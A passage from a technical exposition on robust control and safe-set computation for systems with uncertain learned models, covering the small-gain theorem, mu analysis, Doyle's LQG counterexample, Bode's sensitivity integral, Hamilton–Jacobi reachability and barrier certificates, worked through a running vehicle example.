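With k = 0.6, a deviation of 0.5 falls to at most 0.38, then 0.30, and so on towards 0.1. The bound stops shrinking there because 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.1. The constant part of the error, 0.03, affects how close the state gets to the operating point, but not whether the loop is stable. The calculation holds while |x| is at most 0.5, because a larger deviation would need a correction above the limit of 0.3.

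### The small-gain theorem

This arithmetic no longer works directly when there are many state variables and the error may depend on the past as well as the present, so the engineer uses the small-gain theorem instead. The engineer splits the loop into two blocks. Block M is the known part, the nominal model together with its controller, and it maps the error e to the state x. Block Δ is the unknown part, and it maps x back to e. The gain of a block is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If M is linear, its gain is its greatest amplification of a steady oscillation at any frequency, which is called the H-infinity norm and written ‖M‖∞.

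NASA's workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) states the theorem for linear blocks that are stable on their own. The loop is stable for every Δ with a gain below m if and only if the gain of M is at most 1/m. The largest error that the loop is sure to tolerate is therefore 1/‖M‖∞, its stability margin.

In the running example, M is x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) + e(t), and its gain is 1/(1 − |1.1 − k|). With k = 0.6, the gain is 2, so the loop tolerates errors up to 0.5|x|, more than the 0.2|x| in the bound. With k = 0.2, the gain is 10 and the margin is only 0.1. Requiring a margin above 0.2 again gives the range of k from 0.3 to 1.9.

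A small gain is enough because it shrinks a disturbance on every pass round the loop. Each pass through M and Δ multiplies the disturbance by at most g, the product of their gains. If g is below 1, the original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) times the original. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese make the same argument algebraically in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. Instability would require a signal that the loop returns at full strength, which is impossible if every pass shrinks it. They add that this half of the theorem also holds for nonlinear systems and for systems that move in steps. The nonlinear case matters here because the error of a learned model is rarely linear.

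The other half of the proof constructs a harmful error. It takes a frequency at which M amplifies by more than 1/m and chooses a Δ, such as an amplifier with a suitable delay, that exactly reverses M's effect on the size and timing of an oscillation at that frequency. The oscillation then returns unchanged and never dies out. For k = 0.2, the constructed error is e = 0.1x, which gives the vehicle a growth factor of 1.2. For k = 1.8, it is e = −0.3x, which gives a growth factor of 0.8. Without the controller, this second vehicle would drift back to the middle of its lane, but the controller makes it swing from side to side forever. NASA recommends testing the constructed error in a detailed nonlinear simulation to see whether it does the same damage.

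Most models predict the response to slow inputs better than the response to fast ones. In the NASA lecture's example, the model is accurate to within 10 per cent for slow inputs and gets worse above 2 radians per second. A controller that acts on frequencies up to about 6 radians per second tolerates 3.3 times the stated error. A faster one, which acts on frequencies up to about 30, can go unstable with only 70 per cent of the stated error. A test on the nominal model gives little warning of this, because the faster loop's phase margin (the extra lag it can tolerate at one critical frequency) is 76 degrees, which engineers would normally consider generous.

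The theorem is often too pessimistic because it covers every error of the stated size, including errors that cannot happen. Dahleh and colleagues give two cases. In the first, a system has two separate sources of error, but the theorem treats them as if each could feed into the other. In the second, the timing of the error is partly known. The running example has a simple version of the second case. If the only thing that can go wrong is a heavier load, the growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3. Any k between 0.3 and 2.1 is then safe, but the theorem guarantees safety only up to 1.9 because it also covers lighter loads. Woolcock and Schmid (2024), in *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems*, extend the theory to use timing information and find that combining it with limits on the error's size gives less pessimistic margins than limits on size alone.

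The form of the error model also matters. Engineers often add a stable error block to the nominal model's output, which assumes that the model has every unstable mode exactly right. Dahleh and colleagues point out that feeding the error back from the output avoids this assumption. The running example uses this feedback form, since its error e depends on x. Without this feedback, its error bound could not cover growth factors both above and below 1.

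### Designing with more knowledge of the error

H-infinity design applies the theorem by searching for a controller that makes the gain of M small. IEEE's *H infinity control* describes the general problem as finding a stabilising controller that keeps a weighted version of this gain below a chosen threshold. The weights encode what the engineer knows about the size of the error at each frequency, and what counts as good performance. In 1989, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis published a method that made the search practical on a computer.

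In the running example, the best feedback of the form u = −kx has k = 1.1. This reduces the gain of M to 1, and the loop then tolerates any constant growth factor between 0.1 and 2.1. But the correction reaches its limit at a deviation of only 0.27. A sensible designer would therefore add a weight that penalises large inputs, which would give a smaller k.

H-infinity design still treats the error as a single block. The structured singular value, usually written μ, accounts for which parts of the system the error can link. If the smallest error of the permitted form that destabilises the loop has size m, then μ is 1/m. Its value can depend greatly on which forms of error the engineer permits. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, gives an example of a system with several channels that tolerates an error of size 2 if the error scales all channels equally, but only 0.004 if it can mix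 them in any way.

NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) includes a small workshop example in which the second of two inputs has a strong side effect on the first output. The strength of both inputs can be wrong at once by a factor of nearly a thousand without causing instability. But if about a fifth of the first command leaks into the second channel with its sign reversed, the loop becomes unstable. The engineer has to decide whether such a leak is physically possible, since no calculation on the nominal model can determine that.

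The second system, a simplified spinning satellite, can be destabilised even by separate errors in its two inputs. It becomes unstable when one input is 10 per cent stronger than assumed and the other is 10 per cent weaker, although each loop looks robust when tested alone. Lehtomaki and colleagues saw this weakness in the military specifications, which varied one feedback path at a time.

*dkpy* (2025), which describes a Python package for robust control, explains that μ generally cannot be computed exactly, so engineers work with an upper and a lower bound. To find the upper bound, they rescale the signals between M and Δ without changing the permitted errors, and look for the scaling that gives the smallest gain. The lower bound comes from a particular error that destabilises the loop, so only the upper bound proves safety. In one NASA example, the two bounds are close, and show that the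 loop tolerates 2.213 times the modelled error but fails for some error 2.217 times the modelled size. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) designs a controller by alternating between finding the best scaling for a fixed controller and the best controller for a fixed scaling.

In another example from the workshop, a flexible structure rings at 13 radians per second, and two controllers deal with the ringing differently. The first reduces its response well before that frequency. The second has a notch filter, which cancels the ringing at the frequency the model predicts. On the nominal model, the second controller is twice as fast and has a larger phase margin (65 degrees against 55), but it tolerates errors of only 3.7 per cent in the ringing's frequency and damping, while the first tolerates about 63 per cent. A controller that cancels a detail of the model depends on that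 detail being right, and a learned model may contain many details that the data hardly determine.

### Doyle's counterexample

An optimal controller can be just as fragile. In the 1970s, engineers already knew that optimal control was very robust when the controller could measure the whole state, and they hoped for similar guarantees when it could not, as in LQG control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantees exist.

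The example has two state variables, which obey

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu,

apart from random disturbances. A noisy sensor measures x₁ only. The number m is the true strength of the input, which the designer believes to be 1. The LQG controller runs a copy of the model to estimate both variables, corrects the estimates with each measurement, and computes u from them. If q is the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on inputs, the best feedback multiplies the sum of the two estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q). If σ is the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise, the best correction to each estimate is d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the gap between the measured and the expected x₁.

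The loop can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0  and  1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10. The first condition requires m to be above 0.92, and the second requires it to be below 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.93. The controller is optimal for its model, yet it fails if the actuator is slightly more than 1 per cent stronger than the designer thought. Larger values of q and σ reduce this tolerance further, to about a hundredth of one per cent at q = σ = 10,000. Doyle noted that designers often made these same changes, by lowering the penalty on inputs or assuming stronger disturbances, because they believed this would make a controller less sensitive.

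The trouble comes from the controller's internal copy of the model, which assumes m = 1. Whenever the controller acts, its estimates move by the wrong amount, and its next action is based on those wrong estimates. With the same plant and q = 60, a controller that measures both variables is stable for every m above 0.2.

That robustness is a general property of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for a fully measured state. The loop remains stable if the strength of its input falls to half the assumed value or rises without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* lists the conditions on the cost function, which must penalise both deviations and inputs but not their product. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. The running example moves in steps, so no gain has an unlimited margin.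 With k = 0.6, an input more than 3.5 times as strong as assumed makes even the nominal loop unstable.

Doyle's plant is not hard to control. In the calculations in *doyle counterexample*, a simple hand-tuned PID controller, which responds to the measured error, its running total and its rate of change, tolerates any input strength above a third of the assumed value. The same note repeats the LQG design with a different assumption about how disturbances enter. When the assumed disturbances are extremely strong, the design recovers almost all of the LQR's margin, tolerating input strengths from 0.474 to 167 times the assumed value. Doyle had suggested a similar approach, adding fictitious noise to the filter's design and accepting estimates that are no longer optimal. So a fallback controller that works from estimates can be robust, but its designers have to check the margin themselves.

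### When ignoring the error works

Fitting a model and then treating it as the truth, which control engineers call certainty equivalence, performs very well when the model is good enough. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses this approach for linear systems with unknown coefficients, where the controller should minimise the long-run average of squared deviations and squared inputs. If every estimated coefficient matrix is within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's average exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times ε². For an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which allows for the error explicitly, the guaranteed bound on this excess is of order ε.

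The square appears because a cost curve is flat at its minimum. An error of ε in the model shifts the controller's gain by an amount of order ε, and a small shift away from the best gain raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the shift. If the cost in the running example counts only deviations, and inputs are unlimited, the best k is the true growth factor. An engineer who trusts the model sets k to 1.1. The average squared deviation is then 1 per cent above the minimum if the true factor is 1.2, and about 4 per cent above if it is 1.3. Since ε usually falls as 1/√N with N data points, the extra cost of certainty equivalence falls as 1/N, while the guaranteed bound for the robust design falls only as 1/√N.

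Mania and colleagues stress, however, that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller ε for the certainty-equivalent controller than for the robust one. The running example shows this if we change the cost function to penalize inputs heavily and deviations very little. The best gain for the model is then about 0.19, and the loop is unstable if the true growth factor exceeds 1.19. The error bound from the 64 recorded steps allows growth factors up to 1.3, and the engineer would need about 310 steps to lower that limit to 1.19. With a robust design, the engineer would choose a gain above 0.3 from the start, accepting a higher input penalty but needing no further data.

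The same paper proves an ε² guarantee for LQG control. This is consistent with Doyle, who showed that no single margin holds for every LQG problem. Mania and colleagues show that each problem has its own margin, whose size depends on the system, and that the ε² law applies within it. With q = σ = 60, errors in the input's strength must be well below 1 per cent for the law to apply. The condition they prove is also very strict, because the limit on ε shrinks with the eleventh power of a number that grows with the size of the system's matrices. If that number is 10, the factor is a hundred billion. The real tolerance is probably far larger, but an engineer can't use the theorem to confirm that a particular fitted model is good enough.

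The choice also depends on what the controller is for. A primary controller that runs all day benefits from a lower average cost, and a monitor is in place in case it fails. A fallback controller runs rarely and has no backup, so tolerating a larger model error is worth a few per cent of extra cost.

### Limits that no design escapes

Better design cannot remove every weakness, because feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. The sensitivity S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency, so values below 1 are an improvement and values above 1 are a deterioration. In a linear loop with one sensor and one actuator, whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies, every stabilising controller obeys Bode's integral:

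∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes),

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards. For a system that is stable without control the right-hand side is zero, and improvements and deteriorations cancel exactly. For an unstable system the deteriorations must outweigh the improvements. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture given at a control conference in Florida, made this result a starting point for judging dangerous applications.

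The discrete-time version is easy to check in the running example. The average of ln|S| over all frequencies is ln 1.1 for every stabilising k. With k = 0.6, the feedback multiplies the effect of a steady push by 0.2 and the effect of a push that changes sign at every step by 1.4. With k = 1.1, the two factors are 0.1 and 2.1. The gain of 0.19 from the case with heavily penalised input gives a sensitivity of 1.1 at every frequency, so it doesn't suppress disturbances at any frequency.

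In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt", because the control designer, like a ditch digger, can move it around but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the designer can't make the dirt harmless by spreading it thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies, because the loop would have to behave in a precisely known way over that whole range, and no physical system does. Beyond some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, the model is no longer reliable, so all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

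Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the consequence. If all its mass is at the top, a stick of length L falls away from vertical at the rate √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster. Human reactions limit the available bandwidth to perhaps 10 to 15 radians per second. If the person keeps the sensitivity equal at all frequencies up to a bandwidth Ω, it is exp(π√(g/L)/Ω), the lowest peak any strategy can achieve with that bandwidth. The table uses Ω = 12.5. Its last column applies the small-gain theorem to an error that feeds a fraction of the stick's measured motion back into that motion.

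| Length of stick | Growth rate, per second | Lowest possible peak sensitivity | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 1.7 | 57% |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 0.5 m | 4.4 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 0.25 m | 6.3 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 0.1 m | 9.9 | 12 | 8% |

Stein says serious trouble starts at about a foot and a half (0.45 m). The calculation does not depend on skill or design method, so any controller with the same bandwidth would have the same difficulty.

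The same sum explains a long dispute about the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its instability grew at about 6 per second in some flight conditions, and Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. Given the performance the aircraft needed at low frequencies, its peak sensitivity could not be below about 1.75, which is too high to guarantee the usual military margin of 45 degrees. Several design teams using advanced tools failed to meet the specification, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed it. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. By that rule, a human fallback controller can comfortably handle only deviations that take roughly a second or longer to grow by a factor of 2.7, so the monitor needs an automatic fallback for faster ones.

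A more recent study, Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, tested how far such a calculation can be trusted. The X-59, a NASA aircraft designed to fly faster than sound with a quieter boom, had also had difficulty meeting the usual margins. Grauer first went back to the X-29, where detailed models confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second but not Stein's explanation of it. Stein had attributed the limit to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computers, and had described available bandwidth as a property of the hardware. Grauer traced the limit to the actuators combined with the control law, which had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to about 40 radians per second. The integral of log sensitivity over frequency stayed the same, as Bode's result requires.

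The X-59's worst instability grows at about 3.1 per second, half the X-29's rate, but its airframe also begins to flex at about half the frequency, so the control problem is not much easier. Grauer compared the simple formula with 203 linear models from the most unstable part of the flight envelope. With a bandwidth of 25 radians per second, estimated from the hardware, the formula predicted lower peak sensitivities than the models had. The gain and phase margins computed directly from the same models were still acceptable, because a high peak sensitivity weakens the guarantee on those margins without necessarily reducing the margins themselves. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and still prefers direct analysis of the linear models, tests with several errors at once, and many randomised simulations.

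## Computing the region that can be held

A controller can tolerate the model error near the operating point and still lose the system further out, because its input is limited. In the running example, an uncorrected deviation grows by 0.1|x| per step, and the largest correction is 0.3. If the model were exact, the controller could hold any deviation up to 3, which is beyond the failure limit of 2. If the error can reach δ|x| + 0.03, growth and error together use up the whole correction at the deviation r where 0.1r + δr + 0.03 = 0.3, so

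r = 0.27 / (0.1 + δ).

| δ | Largest deviation the controller can hold | Share of the constraint set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (the formula gives 2.7, beyond failure) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 15% |
| above 0.89 | none | 0% |

At δ = 0.89 the limit is 0.27, which is also the largest deviation that one correction can cancel completely. With any larger error, the safe set disappears.

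The gain has little effect on this limit. With δ = 0.2, gains of 0.6 and 1.1 both hold deviations up to 0.9, provided the controller applies its maximum correction of 0.3 whenever its formula gives a larger value. The linear calculation in the previous section covered deviations only up to 0.5 for the first gain and 0.27 for the second. The methods below find the rest of the region when the system has more than one state variable and nobody can solve for r by hand.

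### Why stability is only local

Stein notes that if the control input is bounded, any loop with an unstable component is only locally stable. Deviations in the unstable direction grow at a rate proportional to their size, but the correction is limited, so it cannot stop a large enough deviation from growing. The same holds if the limit is on how fast the input can change.

Suppose the correction in the running example can change by at most 0.1 per step. The vehicle is at x = 0.5, and the learned controller is applying an outward correction of 0.3 when the fallback takes over. The fallback needs six steps to bring the correction to −0.3. In the worst case, the deviation grows to 0.88, 1.27, 1.69 and 2.12, so the vehicle fails at the fourth step, although 0.5 is well inside the safe set calculated above. With this limit, whether a position is safe also depends on the last input, so the state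 must include that input as a second variable.

Stein simulated a simplified X-29 controller with rate limits and found a similarly sharp stability boundary. The aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, a slightly larger command made it diverge. The Saab Gripen, a fighter whose instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, crashed on landing during an early test flight in February 1989. Its control hardware had apparently worked, and the official explanation was an unstable oscillation in which the actuators reached their limits. A redesigned version crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons.

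Stein's other case is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The rules allowed sustained operation only above 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the night of the accident in April 1986, power fell far below that limit, and the operators partly restored it by withdrawing control rods until only six to eight remained in the reactor, although the rules required 30. When steam began to build up, the automatic controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Power rose to an estimated hundred times the rated capacity.

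According to Stein, no hardware failed. The control system, including its operators and their rules, had brought the plant to a state from which it could not recover, so the plant had left its safe set before anything visibly went wrong. The operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could still have saved it. Stein faults the designers for relying on written rules to keep the reactor out of the unstable region instead of insisting on hardware that enforced the limit.

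### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller brings the system back to the operating point. Engineers usually estimate it with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step from every state where 0 < V ≤ c, a system that starts in the set where V ≤ c never leaves it and moves towards the operating point.

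To allow for model error, the engineer requires V to fall even under the worst error within the bound. Take the fallback u = −0.6x, capped at 0.3 in size, and let V be |x|. The previous section showed that V falls towards 0.1 from any deviation up to 0.5. Beyond 0.5, where the cap applies, the next deviation is at most 1.3|x| − 0.27, which is smaller than |x| only when |x| is below 0.9. The system therefore moves towards the band between −0.1 and 0.1 from any starting deviation below 0.9.

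With several state variables, the usual choice is a quadratic function, V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. For a linear system, an engineer finds P by solving one matrix equation, and the sets V ≤ c are ellipsoids. This takes little computation, but the true region may have a very different shape. If that region were a ten-dimensional cube, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill about 0.25% of its volume.

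Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point to a second source of waste. A single Lyapunov function must decrease for every value of the uncertain parameters, including combinations that are not currently present. Their method starts with a small core region where they prove that neighbouring trajectories always move closer together. It then follows sets of outer states forward in time and adds those that provably reach the core.

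Following a set of states forward in time introduces its own error, because the computer encloses a curved set in a simpler shape at every step and the excess accumulates. Jäger and colleagues limit this error by dividing the states and parameters into small pieces and certifying each separately. A robot can then look up the region for its current conditions instead of using one region that must cover all conditions.

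### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A Lyapunov function certifies a region for one controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest region that any controller can hold, by treating control as a game. The controller tries to keep the system away from failure, and an opponent chooses the error, within the bound, to push the system toward failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the opponent may respond to the controller's choice. Real model error does not react to the controller's input, but one of the possible errors will be the worst for that input.

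The calculation works backwards from failure. Let V₀(x) = 2 − |x| be the present margin, and let V_k(x) be the smallest margin over the next k steps if both sides play as well as possible. Then

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ 2 − |x|, max over u of min over e of V_k(1.1x + u + e) }.

The system can be held in the allowed region for k steps from any state where V_k is not negative. In the running example, these are the states with |x| at most 0.9 + 1.1/1.3^k.

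| Steps to survive | Largest deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| no limit | 0.90 |

The vehicle that started at x = 1.5 and failed at the third step fits the table, since 1.5 lies between the limits for two and three steps. A region computed for a finite horizon is always at least as large as the safe set, so it can include states from which failure is eventually unavoidable. For example, a vehicle that starts with a deviation of 0.95 can be held for ten steps but not forever.

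For systems that move continuously, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over e of ∇V · f(x, u, e) } = 0,

with V = l at the end of the horizon. Here l is the margin to failure, f is the velocity of the state, and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The term with the maximum and minimum, called the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the controller can raise the margin against the worst error. The maximising input also supplies the fallback controller.

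Model error may depend on the input as well as on the state. If the correction in the running example can be 20 per cent weaker than expected, full correction may deliver only 0.24, and the safe set shrinks from 0.9 to 0.7. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, solve the game for this kind of error. When the error bound is so wide that an input might push in either direction, their safe controller sets that input to zero. They take the bound from disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which they call a heuristic measure.

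Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, use no nominal model at all. They fit a Gaussian process to recorded velocities, surround its estimate at each state and input with an ellipsoid of plausible velocities, and let the opponent choose the worst one. The computed region then lies inside the true safe set with a chosen probability. In a simulated system with two state variables and 100 noise-free measurements, a higher confidence level cost a good deal of the region:

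| Confidence | Share of the true safe set recovered, guarantee for all states and inputs | Share recovered, guarantee only on the computer's grid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 63% | 75% |
| 99% | 55% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 49% | 68% |

The test system was a random draw from the Gaussian process that the method assumes. For a real system, the stated confidence depends on how well that assumption holds.

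### When the error bound has to be right only at the edge

The results so far require the error bound to hold at every state. Fisac and colleagues prove that a much weaker condition is enough for a system that moves continuously. Let V now be the value of the game with no time limit, and let α be any level of at least zero. If the error bound holds at every state where V = α, the safe controller keeps the system inside the set where V ≥ α, however wrong the bound is in the interior of that set.

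The proof has two steps. First, at any state on the edge, the safe input keeps V from falling under any error within the bound, because otherwise the backward calculation would not have converged. Second, a continuous trajectory must reach the edge before leaving the set, and at the edge the controller applies the safe input and the bound is correct, so errors in the interior cannot take the state out of the set.

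In a continuous version of the running example, dx/dt = 0.1x + u + e, the controller can hold |x| ≤ r for every r up to 0.9. If the bound is wrong at 0.9, perhaps because the road surface changes there, but right at −0.7 and 0.7, the controller can still hold |x| ≤ 0.7. The theorem does not determine which levels are trustworthy, so a monitor has to estimate that from data collected in operation.

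The argument fails when the system moves in discrete steps, because the state can jump over the edge of the region. Suppose the error bound holds at the edges, x = ±0.9, but the true error at x = 0.6 is 0.6, four times what the bound allows. Even with full correction, the next deviation is 0.96, which is outside the region.

A stepwise system therefore needs a condition on the error throughout the region, though a looser one suffices near the middle. At the operating point, even if the learned controller pushes outward at 0.3, a single step cannot leave the region unless the error exceeds 0.6, twenty times the bound. Beyond |x| = 0.44, the monitor permits some inputs that would bring the worst case exactly to the edge, so the full bound must hold there. Shorter steps narrow this outer band. If the monitor acts ten times as often, and growth, correction and error per step shrink to match,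 the band begins at 0.84.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function certifies that the system stays in a region without requiring it to return to the operating point. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, define a barrier certificate as a continuous function h for which the set where h ≥ 0 contains every permitted starting state and no failed state, and no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. In the running example, h(x) = 0.9 − |x| is a barrier certificate for any controller that keeps the system in the safe set.

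When the input has not yet been chosen, engineers use a control barrier function. At every state in the region, some input must keep the worst next value of h at or above (1 − γ)h(x), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. At x = 0.5, h is 0.4. With γ = 1, the worst next deviation can be at most 0.9, so any input up to 0.22 is acceptable. Lowering γ to 0.5 reduces these limits to 0.7 and 0.02. The learned controller's proposed input of 0.3 is too large in both cases.

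A function that measures the distance to failure is usually not a valid barrier. With h = 2 − |x| and γ = 1, the test at x = 1.5 allows u = 0 because the worst-case next deviation is 1.98. From 1.98, the worst-case next deviation is at least 2.30 for every input, so no input passes the test. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing valid barriers for nonlinear systems with limited inputs as an open problem.

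The function 2 − |x| is a valid barrier for the nominal model, which can recover from x = 2, but the real system cannot hold the set it describes. Adding an error term to the test at each step does not repair such a barrier, because the set stays the same. Wang and colleagues criticise a popular line of work for assuming that a barrier built for the nominal model also works for the real system.

If the errors are random with a known distribution, a stochastic barrier certificate can bound the probability of failure from states outside the safe set. The certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every failed state, and does not rise on average from any other state. The probability of ever failing from x₀ is then at most B(x₀). By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with 20 pence, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one in five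 chance of ever reaching a pound, because a higher chance would mean the gambler's average wealth had risen.

Suppose the error in the running example always has its maximum size, and a fair coin decides at each step whether it pushes outward or inward. Let B be zero inside 0.9 and (|x| − 0.9)/1.1 outside. B reaches 1 at the failure limit and, under full correction, never rises on average, so it is a valid certificate. From x = 1.5, B is 0.55, so the vehicle has at least a 45 per cent chance of never failing. The true chance is about 86 per cent, so this bound is loose, but the worst-case analysis gives no guarantee from there.

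The guarantee depends on the disturbance following the assumed random distribution, so a steady outward crosswind would invalidate it. With Gaussian noise, there may be no useful B whose expected value never rises. The engineer can then allow the expected value to rise by up to c per step, which gives a failure probability of at most B(x₀) + cK over K steps.

### Systems with many state variables

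The standard way to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is to store V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table lists the number of grid points at 81 points per variable and, for comparison, the number of coefficients in a quadratic Lyapunov function.

| State variables | Grid points | Coefficients of a quadratic V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 3 |
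| 3 | 531,441 | 6 |
| 6 | 280 billion | 21 |
| 13 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 91 |

Describing a drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate takes about 13 variables. Bansal and colleagues review ways to break such systems into smaller ones, but these methods work only when the dynamics have the right structure.

Recent work replaces the grid with a neural network. In DeepReach, the best-known method, the network takes a state and a time and returns V. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach's training, which penalises the amount by which the network violates the equation at randomly sampled states, starting at the end of the horizon and working backwards. The computation required no longer depends directly on a grid, but the method has difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics.

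Because this penalty treats errors in both directions alike, the network may classify an unsafe state as safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) change the penalty to aim for a margin ε on the safe side of the equation, which pushes V below its true value. They prove that if the network achieves this margin at every state, its unsafe set contains the true one even when the model's Hamiltonian is off by up to ε. In simulated pursuits between two aircraft, the collision rate stayed roughly constant until the error in the aircraft's speeds reached about ε, and then rose.

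The theorem requires the margin to hold everywhere, which a trained network does not achieve. Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points and could conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that the violation stays below a computed level on 99 per cent of the sampled space. The remaining one per cent could include much of the boundary.

In their closed-loop tests, both safety filters prevented fewer collisions when the state had more variables. All runs began at states that are safe under the exact solution, against a pursuer whose strategy came from another trained network. With three state variables, 21.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision without a filter, 4.0 per cent with DeepReach and 0.4 per cent with ConDR. With six variables describing the same kind of encounter, the figures were 16.0, 9.8 and 7.8 per cent. ConDR had fewer collisions than DeepReach in both cases, but with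 six variables it still failed in about one in thirteen recoverable situations, which is far from a worst-case guarantee.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 40 state variables. It trains a separate network for each slice of time and counts a state as safe only if two different estimates agree. Its evaluation also shows that an average score can mislead. On the 40-variable system, a rival method based on DeepReach looked best by volume, because only 0.25 per cent of the states it classified as safe failed, compared with 3.04 per cent for Contract2Reach. But on 100 two-dimensional slices through the same system, the rival's boundary had the wrong number of pieces on 72 and was missing on 9. Contract2Reach's boundary had the wrong number of pieces on 27 and was never missing. For a drone with 13 variables, there was no exact solution to compare the boundary with.

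These larger results do not yet cover approximate models. The equations in *Contract2Reach* contain no error term, and neither do those in the 9- and 13-variable tests by Givens and colleagues. The largest system in either paper with an opponent that chooses disturbances has six variables, which a change of coordinates reduces to three.

Checking a learned region afterwards can make it more reliable. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to shrink a learned region to one with a probabilistic certificate. While the system runs, the method recovers some of the excluded states by checking more closely around the current position. Another way to save computation is to give up on finding the largest region. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes backup barrier functions, whose region includes only the states that one fixed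 backup policy can keep safe. The monitor checks this by simulating the policy forward from the current state, so it needs no grid.

### Learned certificates and where verification stops

Engineers can also train a network to be the Lyapunov or barrier function. Training penalises violations of the defining conditions at sampled states, and *Transferable Neural CBFs* lists several designs that rely on this training alone. A function can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and still violate them in between, so proving that they hold throughout the region requires a further step.

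The usual procedure alternates between training and verification. A solver searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the procedure adds that state to the training data and resumes training. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid for the model. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) verifies learned Lyapunov functions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

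Ren and colleagues' verifier handles networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the edge of the region, where h = 0, is made of flat facets. The region is invariant if and only if the system's velocity never points outward through any facet. The verifier finds one linear piece that the edge crosses, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole edge. Because the condition is exact, a failed check proves that the region is not invariant, whereas earlier methods could reject a valid certificate. Verification can still require a lot of computation, since a network with 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ pieces, although the edge usually crosses far fewer.

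*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. During training, the method passes whole sets of states through the network and penalises any violation a set might contain. When the penalty reaches zero, the certificate is valid by construction. Computing time grows polynomially with problem size, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most of the paper's benchmarks, especially those with many dimensions.

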